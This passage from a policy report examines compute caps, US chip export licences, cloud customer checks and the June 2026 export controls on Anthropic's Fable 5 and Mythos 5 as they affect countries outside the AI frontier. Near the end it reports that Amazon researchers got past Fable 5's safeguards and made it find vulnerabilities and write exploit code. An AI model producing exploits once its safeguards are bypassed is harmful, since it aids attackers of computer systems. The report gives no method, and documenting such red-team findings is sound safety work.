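The leaders would keep their advantage in chips for longer. MIRI's draft lets companies keep ownership of their chips under supervision, and the Council could limit annual production to replacements and modest growth. Those limits could leave the United States and China with most of the world's AI computing for as long as the agreement lasted, possibly decades. Leading companies would also keep their unpublished knowledge of how to train large models. They couldn't use it for banned training, but it would give them a head start if the ban ended.

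Supporters of a cap answer that countries can share the benefits of AI without racing to build it, but they offer few firm commitments. Under Miotti's treaty, members would work together "in good-faith" to distribute the benefits of safe AI, but the treaty includes no fund, schedule or guaranteed access to models. MAGIC would at least hire researchers from every member country, so latecomers could join the only permitted frontier research.

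Setting the same cap for everyone above today's frontier would give latecomers a chance to catch up in training compute, while a cap of 10^24 FLOP would make the leaders' existing models impossible to match. If Aguirre's limit of 10^27 FLOP stayed fixed and the largest training runs kept growing fourfold a year, the leaders would reach it in about six months. The hypothetical laboratory, growing at the same rate, would reach it in about four and a half years and could then train at the same scale as the leaders.

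Scher and colleagues would probably reject the higher cap as too dangerous, because they think nobody knows how much training compute would cause a catastrophe. Whether latecomers should accept the lower cap depends mostly on whether they agree about that danger. A government that thinks extinction is a realistic prospect might accept a permanent disadvantage in AI to avoid it, but one that doesn't would give up its national program for little in return.

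### What governments have agreed so far

In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*), but they did not call for a compute cap.

The Paris Call, which Government.nl published as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), followed on 9 November. Its signatories promise to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models, share information about serious incidents and publish evaluation results that aren't sensitive. Developers promise to be able to shut down models under their control, including during training. The declaration sets no compute threshold or common limit on acceptable risk. It refers instead to safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, so a country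 could sign without changing its own threshold.

*Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) listed six governments, and the Dutch version published the next day listed nine, including Sierra Leone. Mistral and Cohere signed the Call alongside OpenAI and Anthropic. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the French group CeSIA complained that the Call lacked enforcement power.

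Neither list of signatories includes the United States or China, and MIRI's plan could not work without them. MIRI suggests that the two countries adopt it in stages, first tracking their own chips and telling each other about major training runs, then negotiating limits they can verify. Other countries would join after the two had settled the main terms.

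## Chip export licences for countries that train no frontier models

Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a US licence to send advanced AI chips to companies in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. None of the nine sovereign models compared earlier comes from these countries. Developers there are far below any frontier threshold, but they now depend on US government permission to own the chips they could use to reach one.

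### What triggers a licence

A chip export licence applies to a shipment, whereas a compute threshold applies to a model and can be reached only by training one. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the chip, its destination and its recipient. Nvidia's H100 has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800, more than three times the main American limit of 4,800. Exporting an H100 to an Indonesian company requires a licence whether the company is a laboratory that wants to train models or a bank that wants to detect fraud.

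Suppose the invented laboratory is in Jakarta and has just ordered its 2,000 A100s. Its planned training run is well below every frontier threshold, but the A100 is just above the chip limit, so the supplier needs a licence before shipping any. If the US government refuses the licence, the laboratory cannot do the run.

Buying the chips from a neighbour would not help, because the rule also covers transfers within a country.

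### The caps of January 2025

The United States had planned something much broader. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions that depended on the country. It divided the world into three groups:

- The United States and 18 close allies, including South Korea, France and Taiwan, could buy chips almost freely.
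- Countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, could expect refusal, as could Macau.
- Everyone else, well over 100 countries, could buy limited amounts. India, Switzerland, Saudi Arabia and the five countries that now need licences were all in this middle group.

Each country in the middle group had a cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Companies with approved status had separate allowances. An Indian company, for example, could have acquired 320,000 H100s. Orders of up to 26.9 million TPP per buyer each year, about 1,700 H100s, needed no licence and did not count towards the cap.

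A country at its cap could still have trained a large model. At the efficiency of the Swiss team that built Apertus, 50,000 H100s training one model would reach 10^26 FLOP in about two and a half months. That fits Harithas's view that the rule was meant to keep the middle group a generation behind the leaders, since the leaders could buy far more chips.

Morrison Foerster describes protests from industry and from American partners and allies. The European Commission, for instance, objected that the rule put some EU members, including Poland, in the capped group. Most companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025, according to Hogan Lovells (2025), but two days earlier the US government announced that it would not enforce the rule.

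The text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, which left companies unsure how much of it still applied. In May 2026, guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) confirmed that the government was not enforcing the destination-based licence requirements for companies headquartered in countries such as Indonesia. These companies could therefore keep buying chips for their own use without a licence until November 2026.

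### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) ended that freedom for the five countries, which it says present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The worry is that chips sold to them will end up in Chinese hands. The rule also restricts data centres anywhere that supply large amounts of computing to Chinese companies.

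The Secretary of Commerce may add any country to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS warns that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a lower status in the export-control system.

This is an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public could comment. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the Commerce Department relied on a 2018 export-control law to skip the usual notice. Comments are open until 19 January 2027, and BIS could revise the rule afterwards. Until then, exporters have to follow it, apart from a conditional 30-day grace period for shipments already on their way.

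Other latecomers also need licences. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule restores licence requirements for three older groups of countries. One group, based on concerns about missile technology, has long included Saudi Arabia, home of Aramco's model, and the United Arab Emirates, home of Falcon 180B.

| Buyer and order | Diffusion Rule, had the US enforced it | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
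| Indonesian laboratory, 2,000 A100s | No licence, because the order is small | Licence |
| Indonesian company, 20,000 H100s | Licence or approved status, within a cap | Licence |
| American cloud company, 20,000 H100s for Jakarta | Licence or approved status, with limits on its computing abroad | No licence, but the exporter must report the shipment |
| Indian company, 20,000 H100s | Licence or approved status, within a cap | No licence |
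| Saudi company, 20,000 H100s | Licence or approved status, within a cap | Licence |
| South Korean company, 20,000 H100s | No licence | No licence |

India gains most from the change, because its companies no longer face a cap and no new licence requirement has replaced it. The small laboratory in Jakarta is worse off than it would have been under the Diffusion Rule. Its 2,000 A100s total about 10 million TPP, well within the old allowance for small orders. That allowance was one of three licence exceptions the Diffusion Rule created, and the only one that Morrison Foerster reports BIS keeping is the exception for chip manufacturing.

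### Why the exemption for American companies matters

An American cloud company can bring chips into Jakarta without a licence if the exporter reports the shipment. An Indonesian company that wants the same chips for a data centre in the city needs a licence. So does a Japanese or French cloud company operating there, because the exemption covers companies headquartered in the United States but not those from allied countries.

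American companies are probably exempt because American officials can question and punish them more easily. The exemption gives them an advantage in five growing markets. An investor choosing between two data-centre projects in Malaysia will probably prefer the one that is sure to get its chips.

The effect on a local developer depends on whether it needs to own chips. Adapting an existing model takes little computing. Fine-tuning a 24-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, the example used earlier, would occupy 128 H100s for about four days. Few developers would buy chips for a job that short, and an American cloud company in the same country could rent them the chips.

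A sovereign AI program is in a harder position, because its purpose is to put computing under national control. An Indonesian state laboratory could rent thousands of chips from an American company in Jakarta and keep its data in the country, but it would still depend on a supplier subject to US jurisdiction. The exemption therefore largely preserves the physical supply of computing but makes domestic ownership slower and less certain.

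It is less clear whether the exemption applies when an American data-centre company houses chips that belong to a local customer. Morrison Foerster describes the exemption as covering American "ultimate consignees or end users", but who counts as the recipient is open to dispute. Operators have good reason to ask BIS about this during the comment period.

### How the five governments responded

Singapore had the most to explain because Megaspeed, the company at the centre of the diversion allegations, has its headquarters there. AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026) reports that two ministries said in a joint statement that they were studying the measure. They called Singapore a "trusted international business hub" and said the government did not condone companies using their links with Singapore to get round other countries' laws.

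Ng's *S'pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking 'trusted access' for legitimate businesses* (2026) reports that Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, then asked for "trusted access" for legitimate businesses. On 18 November, the day before the rule took effect, CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026) reported that the two governments had agreed to follow up on ways to keep that access open. They have committed only to further talks, and Singaporean companies still need licences.

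Thailand was more accommodating. Its vice-minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said "We don't want to be a hub for transshipment" (Ang 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*), and that Thailand had prepared for the rule and would look more closely at data centres. Indonesia was reviewing the rule and asking industry how it might affect operations and investment. Three days before the announcement, Malaysia's trade ministry had said it was working with customs officials to check whether anyone had re-exported chips brought into the country.

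Brazil's government does not appear to have responded publicly. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) criticises the rule for grouping Brazil with four Southeast Asian hubs without explaining why. It gives as the most likely explanation a data centre planned at the port of Pecém for TikTok, whose parent is the Chinese company ByteDance. If so, Brazilian laboratories need licences because of a project that has nothing to do with them, and they can do little to get their country off the list.

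The governments that commented were mainly concerned with trade, investment and their reputations. In their published remarks they said little about domestic AI developers, whereas calls for sovereign models followed India's loss of Fable 5. There seems to be no public estimate yet of what the licences will cost local projects. In mid-November, Singapore and Indonesia were still consulting companies. Serene Nah, who runs the Asia-Pacific business of the American data-centre company Digital Realty, noted that "it's still an interim rule".

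### The American case

American officials say they are closing a route by which Chinese companies obtained chips they could not buy directly from the United States. Ang reports allegations that Megaspeed passed more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms through its subsidiaries in the region. When Indonesian officials raided its local subsidiary during an inquiry requested by the FBI, they found unused server racks with the chips missing, which suggests the chips were never installed there. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it is cooperating with American inspectors.

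One company's conduct is little evidence about five countries and none about Brazil, but it does show the weakness in the earlier system. A supplier could sell to a company in Singapore without a licence, and officials might learn only later that the chips had gone elsewhere. Requiring a licence lets them examine the buyer before anything ships. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule as closing "dangerous export control loopholes", according to the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

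The government also presents the rule as compatible with selling chips abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the United States is "committed to promoting the global adoption of American technology" for legitimate commercial purposes. Most developing countries are not on the list. Companies in India, Kenya and the Philippines can buy the chips without a location-based licence.

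Companies that need an export licence can still obtain large amounts of computing power. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting conditions. At the per-chip speed that SK Telecom planned for the slightly older B200, a cluster of that size could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about two months, and so could cross every compute threshold now in law.

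But those approvals came after months of high-level diplomacy between Washington and two rich Gulf states. A university in Thailand cannot expect the same attention. Politics may also affect the rule's timing. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) notes that the administration issued the rule as President Trump set off for a meeting with President Xi Jinping, and that Trump often threatens or takes action on technology before such meetings. If the rule serves partly as leverage over China, Washington could tighten or relax it for reasons unrelated to what developers in Jakarta do.

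### Which licence decisions would settle the question

By early December the rule had been in force for just over two weeks, too short a time for licence decisions to reveal much. To pass the counterfactual test, a domestic developer must have had the money and a willing supplier, and must have failed to get its chips because of the licence. Four kinds of case would be good evidence that the rule binds:

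- BIS refuses an application from a local developer with no Chinese owners or customers.
- BIS approves far fewer chips than the developer ordered.
- A local developer waits for months while an American cloud company in the same city takes delivery of the same chips.
- A supplier cancels an order because it does not want to apply for a licence.

Delay alone can set a developer back. If the largest training runs grow fourfold a year and a developer has to postpone its next run by six months, the largest runs will have doubled in size by the time it starts. It could reduce that loss by continuing to train on older chips or renting newer ones.

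Quick approvals for local developers would suggest that the licensing rule constrains them little. So would a developer that failed to get a licence but trained the same model on rented chips at a similar price. The rule would then have kept it from owning the hardware, which matters to a government that wants sovereign computing but much less to a start-up.

Outsiders may struggle to find out, because US law generally keeps licence applications confidential. Much of the evidence will have to come from company announcements and trade statistics. Large approvals are likely to be publicised, as they were for G42 and Humain. Small refusals would be more revealing but may go unnoticed. If BIS refused a licence for the 2,000 A100s in Jakarta, for example, it would stop a developer that no frontier-only threshold covers.

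## Renting compute from abroad: customer checks and remote-access licences

US export rules do not stop a developer in Indonesia, India or Switzerland from renting advanced AI chips abroad. But since 19 November 2026 they have restricted large-scale rental by companies headquartered in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The restriction begins at less than a quarter of the computing power needed to reach 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. Data-centre operators must investigate who owns their customers, so developers the restriction does not cover may face questions too.

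### Why latecomers rent

Renting lets a developer train a large model without buying chips it may need for only a few months. If the invented laboratory matched the efficiency of the Swiss team that built Apertus, its run of 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP would take about 1.6 million chip-hours, or 67 days on 1,000 H100s. At Heim and Koessler's price of $1.80 an hour, the rent would be about $2.9 million. The earlier figure of $1.3 million assumes each chip does more work. Buying the chips would cost about $31 million at the 2025 price of $500,000 for 16. The laboratory would own them afterwards, but it would also have to house, power and cool them.

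Rental matters even more to a developer that can't get chips through an export licence. If the US government blocked the Jakarta laboratory from importing its 2,000 A100s, the laboratory could rent similar chips in Japan and send only its code and data across the border. Chinese companies already do this on a large scale. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a policy brief from the think tank IAPS, cites reports that they could use the equivalent of 670,000 H100s remotely, which would increase China's access to advanced AI computing by about 60%.

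Governments also have a reason to prefer rental. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) points out that nobody can take back an exported chip, whereas a cloud provider can see how much computing each customer uses and cut off access at any time. This is a risk for the customer, because the provider or its government could stop a 67-day training run at any point before it finishes.

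### How a know-your-customer scheme works

Banks have to verify their customers' identities, a duty called know-your-customer, or KYC. Egan and Heim proposed that the US government impose a similar duty on companies that rent out large amounts of AI computing. Their scheme would work roughly like this:

1. The provider keeps a running total of each customer's compute. It already bills by the chip-hour, so it can estimate the number of operations without looking at the customer's data.
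2. When a customer approaches a set amount of compute, the provider starts the identity check.
3. The customer supplies its registration documents and the names of its directors and board members. It also identifies its key staff and anyone who owns at least 25% of it or has substantial control, with their dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and identity numbers. The provider checks these details against government registries.
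4. The customer explains in general terms what it wants the computing for.
5. The provider compares the customer with a list of warning signs and reports any high-risk case to the government.
6. The provider keeps records and watches for changes, such as a customer that said it would only run a model but seems to be training one.

Egan and Heim would set the trigger at about the compute used to train GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude 2. They cite an estimate that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train, and argue that anyone working at that scale could afford the checks. Since GPT-4 used more than 10^25 FLOP, the invented laboratory would face no check until its runs had grown more than fivefold. Egan and Heim expect the trigger to cover more developers over time as training runs grow. They want the government to review it regularly and raise or lower it if needed.

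Chip-hours measure compute only roughly. At their rated speed, 1,000 H100s would perform 5.7 × 10^24 FLOP in 67 days, three times as much as the laboratory's run would use. A provider that estimated compute from the rated speed would start checking customers well before their actual use reached the trigger.

Banking also shows how customers might evade the checks. When American banks had to report transactions above $10,000 a day, some customers split their money between accounts or days, and Congress later made this a crime. A developer could divide its work among providers in the same way, which is why Egan and Heim want providers to share information. Even a single provider may struggle to tell what a customer is doing, because training a model and running one both take many chips. Some providers also offer "confidential" computing, which makes it technically impossible for them to see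 the customer's data.

The warning signs include unclear sources of funding, a director affiliated with a research institution in a country of concern, and a request for much more computing than today's best models need. An innocent latecomer, such as a new state-backed laboratory, might easily match one of the first two. The provider would report it to the US government but would not automatically turn it away. The scheme would deny large amounts of computing only to organisations on the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign organisations that exporters may not supply without a licence.

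Egan and Heim also suggest that, if the government made safety practices mandatory, providers could use the checks to confirm that a customer followed them before supplying more computing than the trigger amount. A compute threshold would then help determine who could train a model at all, which would count against thresholds by the standard set out earlier.

### The US proposal of January 2024

The Biden administration proposed its own customer checks three months after Egan and Heim published theirs. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, however little compute they used. Most providers at the time asked only for an email address and a means of payment. American cloud companies would also have had to ensure that foreign resellers checked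 their own customers, which could have affected latecomers that bought American cloud services through a local firm.

The proposal would also have required a provider to tell the Commerce Department when a foreign customer used its services to train a large model whose capabilities could help malicious hackers. The department was to decide which technical features put a model in this category. According to FedScoop, the report would have included the customer's name, address, phone number and IP address. The customer would not have needed permission for the run, but American officials would have known about it. A government paying for a sovereign AI program might object to this disclosure even if it had nothing to hide.

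The proposal would also have let the Secretary of Commerce prohibit or restrict accounts for a foreign person who regularly misused American cloud services, or for people throughout a country where many others did. A national laboratory could therefore have lost its rented computing because of hackers unconnected to it.

Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*, a law firm's summary, called the duties on providers "significant". Earlier in the rulemaking, some commenters argued that skilled hackers would get round identity checks, and others that foreign customers would switch to providers outside the United States. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) supported the aim but predicted the measures would be ineffective.

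The US government does not appear to have adopted the proposal. FR Tracker's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), an automated record of the proposal, lists no matching final rule. In 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which was the basis for the reports on training runs and the checks by resellers. The revocation did not remove the legal basis for the checks on providers' own foreign customers, which came from a separate order Trump signed in January 2021.

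### When renting was not an export

Until November 2026, American export controls mostly did not cover renting computing power. BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its export rules, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A supplier needed a licence to ship a restricted chip to Beijing, but a company there could remotely use the same chip in a Malaysian data centre without one.

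Some members of Congress wanted to close this gap with a ban. Egan and Heim describe a House bill of July 2023 that would have prohibited support for remote use of controlled chips by anyone in China or Macau. They opposed a blanket ban because it would take business away from American cloud companies and encourage China to rely on its own technology or find computing elsewhere.

The Remote Access Security Act would make clear that BIS may regulate remote access to controlled items, and leave BIS to decide what to restrict. The House passed its version, H.R. 2683, by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. The Senate's version, S. 3519, was still in committee when IAPS wrote its brief in mid-2026 and does not appear to have passed since.

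The Senate text explicitly targets China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran and North Korea. It would cover their governments, organisations located or headquartered there, and anyone under their jurisdiction. It would normally not cover a laboratory in India or Indonesia.

The two versions also cover different services. The Senate text applies only to infrastructure services, in which a customer rents machines and sets up its own software. IAPS warns that a barred company could train the same model on a managed platform, where the provider also supplies the training tools, and recommends covering those platforms too. The House text seems to include finished software delivered over the internet, which could give BIS power over access to AI models.

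BIS restricted rental in November without waiting for the Senate, but a new law would make its authority more secure. Morrison Foerster describes BIS's claims in the rule about the legality of earlier rentals as "significant but contestable".

### Customer checks in the January 2026 chip rule for China

BIS has also used chip licences to impose customer checks on data centres in China. Under Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, it considers exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar or weaker chips to China case by case, where it would previously have presumed refusal. A Chinese company that receives the chips may rent them out, but the exporter has to meet conditions on who uses them:

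- The exporter must describe how the recipient will screen its customers to keep out military users, weapons programmes and organisations barred under US rules.
- It must list any planned remote customers that are located in, or ultimately controlled from, China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela.
- It must verify that the recipient and its customers will not pass on the weights of models trained on the chips to users whom the licence application does not name, unless BIS agrees.
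- It must verify that they will not give barred users remote access to any algorithm trained on the chips.

For each of these chip products, BIS also caps the total processing performance (TPP) shipped to China and Macau at half of what the maker has shipped to customers in the United States.

A Kenyan developer could rent these chips from a Chinese cloud company without appearing on the list of remote customers. But the condition on weights might prevent the developer from publishing its model. On a plain reading, publishing the weights would count as passing them to people whom the licence application does not name. The same condition could stop Chinese developers from releasing open-weight models trained on these chips. Latecomers elsewhere would then have fewer such models to build on, even if they never rented the chips themselves.

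The easier review covers only exports to users in China and Macau. If a Chinese company wants the same chips for its own data centre in Malaysia, BIS still applies a presumption of denial to the licence application.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Before November 2026, that Chinese company could have rented chips in Malaysia from another owner instead. Section 744.24 of the export regulations, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added on 19 November, now restricts this. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre if it knows the data centre will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Subsidiaries count if their ultimate parent is headquartered there. BIS says it will review applications case by case.

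Legally, the licence still concerns the movement of chips and not the rental contract. The rule nevertheless reaches rental in several ways, as Morrison Foerster explains:

- **Later changes of use.** A data centre may have bought its chips for local customers. It needs a licence if it later decides to provide more than the limit to Chinese ones.
- **Linked sites.** An operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing a customer's computing among data centres that share work and data as a single system.
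- **Foreign-made servers.** The rule applies to covered chips even after a manufacturer has built them into a server outside the United States.
- **Existing customers.** A data centre that already provided more than the limit has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If it carries on without one, it may "face future export restrictions".

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people. It covers overseas data centres, so renting from one inside the United States still seems possible without a licence.

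#### What 12,000,000 TPP can train

TPP is speed times bit length, so dividing the limit by 16 gives the speed it allows in trillions of 16-bit operations per second:

12,000,000 / 16 = 750,000 trillion operations per second = 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second

About 760 H100s, or 2,400 A100s, have that much computing power at their rated speed. If they achieve 40% of it for 90 days of 86,400 seconds each, they will perform

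7.5 × 10^17 × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 = 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is 23% of the European threshold and 2.3% of the 10^26 threshold used elsewhere. A developer that trained with 8-bit operations could perform up to twice as many operations, because a given TPP allows twice the speed at half the bit length. The total would still be less than half the European threshold.

| Training run | Time with 12,000,000 TPP | TPP needed to finish in 90 days | Equivalent in H100s |
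|---|---|---|---|
| The invented laboratory's, 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 10 weeks | 9 million | 590 |
| DeepSeek-V3's, 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 4 months | 17 million | 1,100 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 13 months | 51 million | 3,300 |
| 10^26 FLOP | Nearly 11 years | 510 million | 33,000 |

The table uses 16-bit operations at 40% of the rated speed throughout.

Section 744.24 limits the computing power a data centre may provide at one time, not the total used to train a model. A Chinese start-up could therefore pass 10^25 FLOP on rented chips, given enough time, without anyone needing a licence. It could also rent from several unlinked data centres, but chips in a single training run must exchange data constantly, so a slow connection between sites would leave them idle much of the time.

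But small customers may use up the limit together. If BIS adds up all the computing a data centre provides to companies from embargoed countries, ten start-ups with 80 H100s each would exceed the limit. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating the computing that serves these customers from the rest.

For the companies it covers, section 744.24 applies at compute levels well below the thresholds in AI safety laws. A Chinese start-up that rented twice the limit for 90 days would perform about 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The data centre would need American permission to supply that computing, even though the start-up's model would fall below the European compute threshold.

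### Who is barred and who is merely checked

Whether a data centre needs a licence depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered. The following examples apply this rule to compute rented from a data centre in Malaysia, assuming it has no other customers from embargoed countries. A thousand H100s total 15.8 million TPP.

| Customer | Use | Is a licence needed to serve it? |
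|---|---|---|
| Indonesian laboratory | 1,000 H100s for training | No, but the operator has to check its ownership |
| Indian start-up with a small Chinese investor | 1,000 H100s for training | No, but the operator has more to investigate |
| Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company | 1,000 H100s for training | Yes |
| Chinese start-up | 500 H100s for training | No, because 7.9 million TPP is below the limit |
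| Chinese online shop | 1,000 H100s for product recommendations | No, because of the exemption |

The Malaysian data centre may still need the separate five-country licence to acquire its chips in the first place, unless its owner is American.

BIS may approve a licence application, but a data centre without a licence cannot lawfully start providing computing above the limit. The requirement affects more than America's main rivals, because the embargo group has long included Zimbabwe, Haiti and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, whose developers are about as far from the frontier as any in the world. They are unlikely to want 760 H100s soon, so for now a lack of money limits them before the licence requirement does. Among latecomers, section 744.24 is most likely to hold back China's start-ups.

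Developers from other countries don't need a licence to rent compute, but BIS expects data centres and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on them, including on any direct or indirect ownership or control from an embargoed country. Using a Japanese or French provider would not avoid these checks, because the rule applies to covered chips wherever the provider is based.

### What the checks cost a developer from an unlisted country

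The paperwork alone should be manageable. Egan and Heim note that a company will already have given its bank most of the information a know-your-customer (KYC) check requires. A university or national laboratory can usually show who controls it. A start-up with many foreign investors may find this harder, especially if some of them invest through funds that do not disclose their backers.

The cost of checking a customer matters most for small jobs. Suppose a provider spends $20,000 of staff time on a thorough check. That is less than 1% of the $2.9 million rent for the invented laboratory's training run. But renting 128 H100s for the four-day fine-tuning job described earlier would cost only about $22,000, so the check would nearly double the price. Requiring checks only above a minimum amount of compute, as in Egan and Heim's scheme, would exempt these customers. The 2024 proposal had no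 such minimum for its identity checks, although providers were to take their own size and risks into account.

Delays are expensive once a developer has reserved its chips. The laboratory's 1,000 H100s cost about $43,000 a day. If the provider suspended the laboratory's account for two weeks to investigate an investor but kept charging rent, the laboratory would lose about $600,000, a fifth of its budget for the run. It could reduce this risk by completing the check before signing the contract.

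A cautious provider may refuse customers that are hard to check. Export law counts awareness of a high probability as "knowledge", so a provider that ignores warning signs cannot claim it did not know. It might lose access to future chips over one Chinese customer that hid its identity, but gain only a few million dollars from an honest laboratory in Jakarta. Small regional providers may know local developers better, but they have more reason to turn away doubtful business because they cannot spread the cost of a compliance department over as many customers as large providers can.

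Defenders of KYC argue that it keeps rental open to customers who are not the target of controls. If a government cannot tell who is using rented chips, it may restrict whole countries, and the laboratory would lose access along with the companies that worry Washington. With reliable checks, a provider can refuse a disguised Chinese subsidiary and still serve the laboratory. Egan and Heim similarly argue for targeted controls over a blanket ban. Section 744.24 is partly consistent with this argument because it distinguishes between customers and does not close a Malaysian data centre to all foreigners.

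The argument is convincing for a start-up that only wants to train a model, but less so for a sovereign AI program that wants computing under national control. Customer checks also did not stop Washington from adding country-wide chip licences for Indonesia and four other countries in the same rule.

The rule could help some latecomers. If data centres in Southeast Asia lose Chinese customers, they may have spare chips and lower their prices for local developers. But investors may also cancel projects that depended on Chinese demand, leaving less computing power to rent in the region. Rental prices and occupancy after the February deadline should give the first sign of which effect is larger.

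## Access to finished frontier models

A country that trains no large models can still lose access to models trained abroad. For 18 days in June 2026, US export controls barred nearly all foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models. Americans lost access too, because Anthropic could not reliably tell which customers were foreign. The government based the controls on what the models could do and who might use them, and training compute does not appear to have been a factor.

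### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public, with strong safeguards against misuse in areas such as cybersecurity. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of vetted partners who defend computer systems.

Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the requirement extended to foreign nationals inside the United States, including the company's own employees. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The company switched off both models for everyone.

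The two sides explain the order differently. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Anthropic complained that he had given no specifics. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

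Anthropic then gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and a Chinese model, Kimi K2.7, and all of them could do it. If those tests are sound, shutting foreigners out of Fable 5 did not keep this particular ability from anyone.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, defended the decision at a House hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he said the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive. The government does not appear to have published that evaluation. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the danger, but Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reports that much of the AI and cybersecurity community was confused about what made these two models uniquely risky.

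### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell a single company, in confidence, that it needs a licence for a particular export. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, he cited section 744.22 of the export regulations, which concerns military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. He also cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose.

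The regulations do treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, but only if the company "releases" the technology. Someone who uses Fable 5 sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights or source code. BIS had long advised companies that remote use of cloud software, like rented computing, was not an export.

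The government would probably reply that a rival could copy the model by distillation. Harvard Law Review compares this to reconstructing source code from object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A skilled engineer can partly do so, yet the regulations do not count giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, so the courts may never settle the question. Four members of Congress, two from each party, had already asked the department for its legal authority, technical evaluations and criteria, according to *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026), from Sam Liccardo's office. Kessler told the House hearing that an "is informed" letter doesn't need the review by other departments that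 a licence application gets.

### How access returned

American organisations regained access first. On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved entities, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. At that point Anthropic was still talking to the government about restoring Mythos access for its international partners.

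To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. It also promised the government earlier access to new models, quick reports of serious safeguard failures and computing power for joint research. Foreign customers could not have sped up the removal of the controls.

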